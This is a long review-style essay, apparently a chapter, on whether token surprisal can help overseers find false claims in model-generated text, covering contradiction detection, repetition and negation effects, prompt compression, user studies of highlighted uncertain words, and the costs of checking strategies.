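Evidence made a large difference on FEVER. On the PolitiFact claims, the method was less accurate than always answering "unsupported", though it did better on a measure that gives both labels equal weight. The evidence for these claims was the justification PolitiFact's journalists had written for their verdicts, so the journalists had already checked each claim.

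"Unsupported" doesn't mean false here. For half of the unsupported FEVER claims, the evidence was merely insufficient.

Lee and colleagues also suggest using perplexity to decide which claims human fact-checkers should see first. On both COVID-19 datasets, more than 80 percent of the top-ranked claims were unsupported at every list length they considered. Overall, 59 percent of the science claims and 77 percent of the PolitiFact claims were unsupported, so the ranking clearly helps with the first set but may help only slightly with the second.

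### Contradictions between two sentences

Shi and colleagues asked a narrower question: are a statement's content words more surprising when the statement contradicts a premise the model has just read? They presented each statement in three ways:

- by itself
- directly after the premise
- in a sentence of the form "Since [premise], therefore [statement]"

For their main results, Shi and colleagues used the third form and averaged the surprisal of the statement's content words. They tested four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Qwen3 and two versions of Llama 3.2.

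Shi and colleagues used three kinds of data. SNLI contains sentences based on image captions, such as "A child climbing a rock" followed by "An old woman sits on a rock". The bAbI pairs say which person is in which place. For the third kind, they generated sentences about capitals, official languages and software companies from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half the pairs in each dataset were contradictions, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. They chose one threshold for each model on separate SNLI pairs and used it for all the data.

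| Data | Pairs | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,000 | 61.5–64.3% | 0.67–0.70 |
| bAbI | 120 | 54.2–72.5% | 0.56–0.87 |
| Wikidata | three sets of 100 | 83–100% | 0.98–1.00 |

The SNLI result is modest. In a sample with SNLI's natural mix, where about 31 percent of pairs are contradictions, Qwen3 was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for always answering "no contradiction."

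The Wikidata scores look far better, but in the examples Shi and colleagues give, the consistent statements repeat their premises word for word. "The capital of Malta is Valletta" follows an identical sentence, while the contradictory statement replaces "Valletta" with "Brasília". A model would separate these pairs almost perfectly just by assigning low surprisal to repeated text. Qwen3 also reached high accuracy on the capitals without a premise, at a higher threshold, so factual knowledge helps too. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that surprisal detects contradiction itself.

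Shi and colleagues also reversed the pairs, making the false sentence the premise and the true one the statement. With no premise, "Valletta" had a surprisal of 0.16 and "Brasília" 18.1. After the premise that Malta's capital is Brasília, the surprisal of "Valletta" rose to 2.5, or to 12.8 in the "Since … therefore" form. This is the right result for the test, because the two sentences contradict each other, but an overseer who followed it would check the true sentence and might skip the false one.

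Accuracy fell on the reversed pairs, most sharply when the model saw the statement alone or directly after the premise. Shi and colleagues think the model's factual knowledge interfered. When the model sees the statement alone, a simpler explanation is that the consistent and contradictory pairs now have the same true statement, so no score could tell them apart. This happens because the two sentences in a consistent pair are identical, so reversing them changes nothing.

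As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, averaging surprisal over a sentence also doesn't test whether the most surprising word is the wrong one. In the bAbI pairs, the last word usually gives the location. Scoring only that word raised the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.92, so averaging had weakened the signal. But this works only because the bAbI sentences follow a fixed pattern. On SNLI, scoring only the last word did worse than averaging.

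*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes a more direct test. The test compares two versions of a prompt and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from the words that should matter.

### Repeated falsehoods

Other experiments confirm that models assign higher probability to words that have already appeared. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put a distracting sentence before an incomplete one and measured how the probabilities of the next word changed. After "Bananas are yellow", "yellow" became a more likely completion of a sentence about where Greece is. Even a single random word, such as "Promotion", became more likely after appearing once. These words typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001. An earlier mention could multiply those probabilities by 10 to 100, which lowers surprisal by 3.3 to 6.6 bits.

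False sentences had a stronger effect than true ones. When the model had to name Greece's continent, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia".

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences across 26 models. In one test, the prompt stated that Paris is part of France and then asked which country Tokyo is in. They measured how probable the Paris sentence was as a response, with and without it in the prompt. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including the sentence raised its average log-probability by 2.02 per token. If the logarithms are natural, surprisal fell by about 2.9 bits per token. False sentences such as "Tokyo is part of France" also became more probable after appearing once.

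Larger models were less affected by true sentences but slightly more affected by false ones. The false sentences also changed what models wrote. After reading one, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 22.4 percent of questions correctly, down from 79.4 percent. The accuracy of the version trained to follow instructions fell from 79.2 to 55.3 percent.

An overseer could keep repetition from hiding a false claim by having the software score each sentence separately, but surprisal could then no longer reflect contradictions between sentences. With an open model, the overseer could instead switch off some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Liu and Chu switched off 2 to 4 percent of them, which roughly halved the effect but lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on questions with no distracting sentence.

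### Negation

Negation is especially difficult because the denied word has just appeared. "John is in the kitchen" contradicts "John is not in the kitchen", so "kitchen" should have high surprisal in the second sentence. But in Shi and colleagues' example, "kitchen" had the third-lowest surprisal of any word at that point, even in the "Since … therefore" form.

"Kitchen" also had the third-lowest surprisal after "John is in the bedroom". When Shi and colleagues asked the same model whether those two sentences contradicted each other, it correctly answered yes. An overseer may therefore learn more by asking a model about a contradiction than by measuring the model's surprisal.

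Lee and colleagues had similar trouble when they added a negated copy of each COVID-19 science claim, such as "5g does not help covid-19 spread", with the opposite label. With two labelled examples, the accuracy of the smallest GPT-2 model fell from 66.8 to 53.0 percent, close to chance.

Those models are old, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which larger models were no better at noticing negation, and sometimes worse, unless they had instruction training. But newer models still make this kind of error. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) added a negation to questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37 to 71 percent of the new answers repeated the old one, such as "Madrid". GPT-5.6 Luna did this 52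 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 percent.

The six open models tested were more likely to repeat their original answer when they had been more confident in it. This suggests that many of these errors have low surprisal, although Yoon and colleagues measured confidence on the original question rather than the negated one.

They traced the cause inside four of the open models. The word "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens other components that promote an alternative, such as "Paris". If the model strongly favours "Madrid", the weakening may not be enough to stop it from predicting "Madrid".

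Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Process Negation* that open models have components that handle negation correctly, but attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts that lead to wrong answers. Disabling that late-layer attention greatly improved accuracy. Surprisal is calculated from the model's final probabilities, so the shortcuts affect it even when an earlier layer has processed the "not" correctly. Some of the N400 experiments found that people's early brain responses can also miss a "not".

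### What prompt compression deletes

Prompt compression is a practical test of the claim that high surprisal marks the important parts of a text. Long prompts take a lot of computation to process, so compression software deletes part of the text before it reaches the model. Some methods delete the least surprising parts. If the claim is right, the model should be able to answer questions about the shortened text almost as well as questions about the full text.

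*Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Selective Context. A small model computes the surprisal of each token, and the method adds up the surprisals within each noun phrase. It then deletes a chosen share of the noun phrases and the words outside them, starting with the lowest totals. Li and colleagues scored each sentence separately because they noticed that models tend to give later text lower surprisal.

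They expected two kinds of text to be safe to delete: wording that is redundant in any language, and content the model learned in training and can supply itself. Deleting the second kind is a problem for fact-checking, because the model also learned popular misconceptions and the software may delete those as redundant.

Deleting by surprisal worked better than deleting at random. With half the text deleted, the model's output had a word-overlap score of 0.64 against its output from the full text, compared with 0.58 for random deletion. With 80 percent deleted, the scores were 0.46 and 0.45. This gives the importance claim some support, unlike the experiment on reasoning text, in which the most surprising half of a solution was less useful than a random half. However, adding up surprisal favours longer phrases, and the software groups only noun phrases, so some of the advantage may come from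 keeping nouns.

In Li and colleagues' example of a compressed research paper, the statement that experiments "demonstrate the superiority of our SSN network in terms of accuracy" becomes "demonstrate our SSN network". The compression removes the claim that the network is more accurate. Researchers often claim that their method is superior, so the removed words are predictable, but they state the paper's main result.

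GPT-3.5 declined to answer 19 of 200 questions about compressed text with 65 percent of it removed, and 27 with 80 percent removed. Of the facts it did state, 5.1 percent and 8.6 percent, respectively, had no support in the answers based on the full text.

*LLMLingua* (2023) also uses a small model to find predictable tokens, but it deletes less from instructions and questions than from worked examples. It can damage numbers and lists. *Parse Trees Guided LLM Prompt Compression* (2024) reports that LLMLingua reduced "1988" to "8" in a news article, while Selective Context kept too many function words. The last digit may have been the only surprising part of the year, but it is useless without the others. This problem is less serious for highlighting, because an overseer who sees a highlighted "8" can still read the whole year.

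Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMLingua-2*, show LLMLingua deleting most of the names from a list of fruit and turning the subtraction "360 - 30" into "36030". They object to using surprisal to decide what to keep because it was not designed for that purpose and depends only on the preceding text, although later text can show that a word matters.

Pan and colleagues instead had GPT-4 shorten thousands of meeting transcripts by deleting unimportant words, then trained a small model to predict which words GPT-4 would keep. The small model reads the text on both sides of each word. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 gave the expected answer to questions about other transcripts from the same collection.

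| Text | Average tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 3,003 | 87.8% |
| Selective Context | 1,222 | 66.3% |
| LLMLingua | 1,176 | 67.5% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 970 | 86.9% |

Deleting by surprisal lowered the score by more than 20 percentage points, whereas the trained model lowered it by less than one and kept fewer tokens. So a third of the text contained most of what GPT-3.5 needed, but surprisal did not identify it well. GPT-4 had mainly kept nouns, adjectives and numbers, so some of the improvement may again come from choosing the right kinds of word.

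The trained model had an advantage on these transcripts because it had learned from similar ones. Its lead over LLMLingua was smaller on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, where it averaged 39.1 and LLMLingua averaged 34.6. On school maths problems, the two methods did equally well.

Even word frequency can be a strong guide. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) tested whether a language model could restore text after software had deleted much of it. With a tenth of the text left, a rule based on word frequency recovered more names and other entities than any of the study's semantic methods. With half the text left, 13 to 17 percent of the entities in the restored texts had no support in the original.

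*LongLLMLingua* (2023) changed the method again, taking the user's question into account when scoring the text. On LongBench, its compressed prompts of about 1,800 tokens averaged 48.0, while the full prompts of more than 10,000 tokens averaged 44.0. Which words matter therefore depends partly on what the reader wants to know, and surprisal computed without the question can't reflect that.

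## What overseers do when shown surprising words

The effect of highlighting surprising words depends on how the overseer responds. Several experiments have tested whether such highlights improve people's checking.

### Programmers and improbable code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment, reported in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI coding model that is now long out of date. One program had no marks, one had marks on improbable tokens, and one had marks on tokens that other programmers had changed.

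The first kind of mark covered tokens with a probability below 0.694 (a surprisal above 0.53 bits). The second kind covered tokens that at least four of six programmers had edited when they corrected each program in advance. The two kinds covered almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

| | No marks | Improbable tokens | Often-edited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes (limit 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
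| Tests passed by the finished code | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the marks, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Marked tokens that people left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| The same tokens, left unchanged by people who saw no marks | – | 77% | 54% |

Highlighting improbable tokens in code gave no benefit over showing the code without highlights. People who saw the highlights hardly changed those tokens more often than people who didn't, and one participant called the highlights "noise, so I completely ignored it".

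People finished about 10 percent sooner with marks on often-edited tokens than with the probability marks, but the advantage over no marks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). The differences in test results could also be chance. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, because 70 percent of people ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44 percent with these marks. But these marks came from people who had already fixed the same code, which is close to giving participants the answers. A real tool would have to predict the edits to code that nobody has corrected yet.

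In one example program, the error was a "1" that should have been "-1", but the probability marks highlighted the function's name, which could have been almost anything and wasn't necessarily wrong.

In another program, the name really was wrong: Codex had written "is_ugly" where the task required "isUgly". The probability marks highlighted the harmless "def" before the name, but not the name itself or the word "end", which doesn't belong in Python. The code reads like Ruby, another programming language, and once a model has started writing Ruby, "end" is easy to predict. Similarly, the later words of a false name have low surprisal because the earlier ones make them easy to predict.

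Good marks also carry a risk, because people may stop looking once they have dealt with them. In one program, the edit-based marks highlighted only a stray "0". Deleting it made the program pass every test, but the program still failed in one rare case. Three of the nine people with those marks submitted this incomplete fix, about the same share as in the other groups. They submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 without marks and 9.1 with probability marks. The groups were tiny, but the times are consistent with this risk.

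### Medical answers with shaded words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested marks on factual text. They showed 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants had at least an undergraduate degree but no medical job. Before deciding whether to accept each answer, they could open its links or search the web.

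One group saw the answer without any measure of uncertainty. A second saw words shaded red according to their probability, and could look up any word's exact probability or hide the shading below a threshold they chose. A third saw one confidence score for the whole answer. The fourth saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

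| | No marks | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the model was right | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the model was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Gave the correct answer | 65.7% | 64.8% |

Shading the doubtful words made people trust the answers more. They agreed with both right and wrong answers about 6 percentage points more often, so their accuracy stayed about the same. The shading also had no significant effect on how often they opened links or searched.

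The paper's text and one table give different figures for agreement with right and wrong answers. The figures above come from the text and average out to the overall agreement rates. In the table, agreement with wrong answers rises from 47.2 to 58.3 percent, which would make the shading look worse.

Marks of doubt might raise trust because a few red words make the rest of the answer look certain. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks offer local reassurance, but they didn't test this. Some participants commented that they used the shading as an "attention guide", while others found it "visual noise".

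People who saw the diagram were no more likely to agree with the model, but they opened links for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent in the group without marks. They also searched the web less. They may have treated the diagram as a check in itself.

The comparison between displays can't show whether it is best to mark words, arguments or whole answers, because the displays also differed in visual design and in how they measured confidence. The shaded words used token probabilities, while the other two displays used the confidence that the model stated when asked. The comparison between shaded words and no marks is easier to interpret, because both groups read the same answers.

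Highlights can also raise trust when they mark something other than uncertainty. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers were right, and some saw highlights on the facts that supported each answer. The highlights cut checking time by nearly 25 percent and helped students recognize correct answers, but made them worse at spotting incorrect ones.

### A case where the marks helped

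Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) report the best result for probability marks in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length, using a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw red highlights on measurements with a probability of 50 percent or less, a second group also saw green highlights on the remaining measurements, and a third saw plain text.

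In the third task, which was designed to mislead, only 26 percent of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53 percent of those with red highlights and 58 percent of those with red and green. The improvement came from extra checking. Among people who began by asking the tool to compare both cars directly, 15 of the 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 5 of 24 in the previous task, where the first answer was usually right. Of the 19 who began this way without highlights, only 2 followed up in either task.

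This experiment differs from the others in ways that made the marks more likely to help. Only measurements could be highlighted, so no one had to work out why a verb was red. This fits the earlier evidence that surprisal is better at ranking details already selected by another method than at finding the details to check.

Checking was also unusually easy. The researchers put the correct measurements into the model's hidden instructions for every query except the first one in the third task. The model was therefore copying numbers in most answers but recalling them from memory in the misleading one, and token probabilities should show that difference clearly. Anyone who asked again got the correct figures. When an overseer checks a report, the errors would seldom have such consistently low probabilities, and asking the same model again would seldom be enough to establish the right answer.

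Even so, more than 40 percent of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

### Reasoning, translation and speech

Marks had much less effect when people had to judge an argument. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice about equally often.

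One group saw the advice with improbable words in red (surprisal above 1.44 bits) or pink (above 0.72 bits). Another saw the advice followed by a sentence asking them to verify the information, and a third saw advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. The coloured words changed people's reliance on the advice the least and lowered their opinion of it. Only the reminder to verify helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. None of the three significantly improved final answers.

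Bo and colleagues avoided questions that depend on knowing a fact, so their result applies only loosely to checking names and dates. A reader who sees a red word in a chain of reasoning has nothing to look up. But the study suggests that a fixed reminder would be a useful comparison for any highlighting tool, because the reminder requires no computation.

Professional translators are closer to an overseer who has to check everything. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no marks, and others saw marks from a trained error detector, from the translation model's own uncertainty, or from earlier corrections by human translators.

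The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts of it switched off. Their uncertainty score was how much each token's log-probability varied across those runs, not its plain surprisal. In the early tests on photo captions, a similar measure, the disagreement between copies of a model, tracked errors better than entropy did.

Sarti and colleagues tested whether the marks pointed to real problems by comparing them with edits by translators who never saw them. In the Italian texts, these translators were 2.75 times as likely to edit text under an uncertainty mark as text without one. In the Dutch texts, the ratio was 1.83. Marks placed at random gave ratios of 1.20 for Italian and 1.14 for Dutch. The uncertainty marks therefore predicted edits better than chance, and about as well as the trained detector's marks.

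None of the marks made translators consistently faster. Italian translators who saw marks edited more than those who didn't, changing 12 to 16 percent of the text rather than 5 percent. Dutch translators who saw marks edited less, changing 9 to 11 percent rather than 14 percent. Each condition had only three translators per language, so personal habits could explain some of these differences.

The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators who saw uncertainty marks corrected 16 to 20 percent more of these errors than translators who did not. The marks covered all 13 errors in both languages, but they would probably cover a smaller share of a model's own errors, because the model chose those words itself.

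Most translators nonetheless said the marks hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some noticed unmarked errors and responded by "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". This is sensible for an overseer who has time to check everything.

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) reports a similar result for people correcting speech transcripts. Highlighting words by the speech recognizer's confidence didn't make correction more efficient, and people didn't find it helpful. Wrong words were rare, and their scores overlapped with those of correct words, so any threshold either missed most errors or flagged many correct words.

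### Programs that act on improbable tokens

False alarms don't make a program less careful, as they can a person, and searching the web takes it far less time and effort. Two well-known systems from 2023 use low probability to decide when to search.

The first, FLARE, has a model draft its next sentence. If the probability of any token in the draft falls below a threshold, the software uses the draft to search for documents, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. Otherwise, the model keeps the draft.

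Varshney and colleagues built the second, a program that picks out the important concepts in each sentence, such as names and dates, and scores them by their token probabilities. It checks the low-probability ones against web search results and corrects any errors before the model writes the next sentence, so that later sentences don't build on them.

When one improbable word triggers a search for the whole sentence, a false alarm on that word can expose an error in another. In the sentence about the Treaty of Ghent, "signed" had a probability of 0.125, "Ghent" 0.25 and the false "1815" 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, FLARE would search because of the harmless verb, and the results would probably correct the year. With a threshold of 0.1, it wouldn't search and the false year would stand. Checking only the concepts would avoid searches triggered by verbs, but at a threshold of 0.2 it would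 also miss this error.

Both systems rely on the clearance claim. They accept a sentence without a search when nothing in it looks improbable, so neither would run a search on a popular misconception.

A program can also show a model the tokens to which it assigned low probability. *SH2* (2024) did this with a small Llama 2 model that had to judge whether summaries contained hallucinations. Highlighting the least probable tokens improved its judgements, especially of the hallucinated summaries, and highlighting 1 percent of tokens was enough. Highlighting the most probable tokens or random ones lowered its precision. This modestly supports using surprisal to choose what a model should recheck, though Llama 2 is now very old.

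Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested whether marks help a model repair its mistakes. They took the marks from TokenHD, a detector they had trained on maths solutions in which other models had labelled the errors, rather than from surprisal. They gave GPT-4o-mini its own incorrect solutions, told it the solutions were wrong, and allowed it up to three attempts to fix each one.

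| Marks shown to the model | Fixed at the first attempt | Fixed within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect tokens | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| The labelled errors themselves | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The token marks achieved most of the possible improvement, but that improvement was small. Even with the errors pointed out, the model failed to fix about four solutions in five, so its main difficulty was evidently solving the problems rather than finding the mistakes. The percentages fit a sample of 236 solutions, of which the model would have corrected 47 with token marks and 40 without marks. Chance could account for much of that difference.

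The same scores were more useful for choosing between answers. Min and colleagues had the model write ten new solutions to each problem it had got wrong. The most common answer was right for 25.8 percent of these problems. The solution with the lowest average error score was right for 31.8 percent, and the best scoring rule reached 35.2 percent. At least one of the ten solutions was correct for 56.4 percent of the problems.

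An overseer's program would also have to decide whether a solution needs repair. In the repair experiment, the model was told that each solution was wrong. If it were given correct solutions with a few false marks, it might introduce errors.

### Who can see the probabilities

Highlighting a model's words by its own surprisal requires the company that runs the model to provide token probabilities. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a system for auditing language models, lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as companies whose interfaces return them, though not necessarily for every model. As described earlier, requests for token probabilities from OpenAI's reasoning models, Claude and some newer Gemini models have failed.

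An overseer may therefore have to choose between a stronger model and one that shows its surprisal. For example, Spatharioti and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in their first experiment but went back to GPT-3 for the one with highlights, because GPT-3.5 didn't provide token probabilities. Losing the surprisal signal may matter less with a reasoning model, because its final answer usually has almost no surprisal once its reasoning has reached that answer.

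Where probabilities are available, the way a tool displays them can affect which words an auditor checks first. *LLM-FACETS* colours tokens red below a probability of 0.2 and orange from 0.2 to 0.4, so that auditors without technical training can see when a model is "guessing". In the Ghent sentence, the harmless "signed" would be red, while the correct "Ghent" and the false "1815" would both be orange. An auditor who took red to mean guessing would start with "signed", the only one of the three words where the model's uncertainty was mostly about phrasing.

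### What each use costs

An overseer can use surprisal to decide which claims to check first, to choose which claims to check at all, or to approve unflagged claims without checking them. Mistakes in the ranking do little harm when it only sets the order of checking, but a lot of harm when the overseer uses it to approve claims.

Suppose the overseer will check everything. Surprisal then changes only how soon they find the errors. If a text has $n_T$ true and $n_F$ false entities and the score has an AUROC of $A$, the average position of a false entity in the queue is

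$$(1 - A)\,n_T + \frac{n_F + 1}{2}$$

A false entity's average place in the queue is the average number of true entities ranked above it plus its average place among the false ones. With 85 true entities, 15 false ones and an AUROC of 0.76, as for the smaller Llama model's long answers, a false entity is on average about 28th, compared with about 50th in a random order. Finding false entities sooner helps an editor who can send a draft back as soon as they find an invented source, or who might run out of time. Software can also sort the queue without colouring the text, which avoids the risk that shading makes people more trusting.

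An overseer who can check only some of the entities gains more from surprisal, but still misses some errors. In the earlier calculation for the same model, checking the 14 marked entities found 5 of the 15 errors, while 14 random checks would find 2. The overseer can tell readers that the other 86 entities are unchecked. A few random checks also make sense, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Finding 5 errors among 14 marked entities might suggest that 36 percent of the text is false, when the true figure is 15 percent.

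Approving the other 86 entities involves exactly the same 14 checks, but readers will now rely on text that no one has verified. If $q$ is the share of unmarked entities that are false, $c$ the cost of a check and $L$ the cost of a missed error, skipping them saves money only if

$$q L < c$$

With 11 percent of the unmarked entities false, an overseer who checked them would find about one error in every nine checks. At five minutes a check, that is about 45 minutes of work per error, so skipping the checks makes sense only if a missed error would do less harm than losing that time. A wrong date in someone's private notes might do less harm than that, but an invented citation in a court filing would almost certainly do more. Programs can check with far less effort, so for them searching is worthwhile even when few of the unmarked entities are false.
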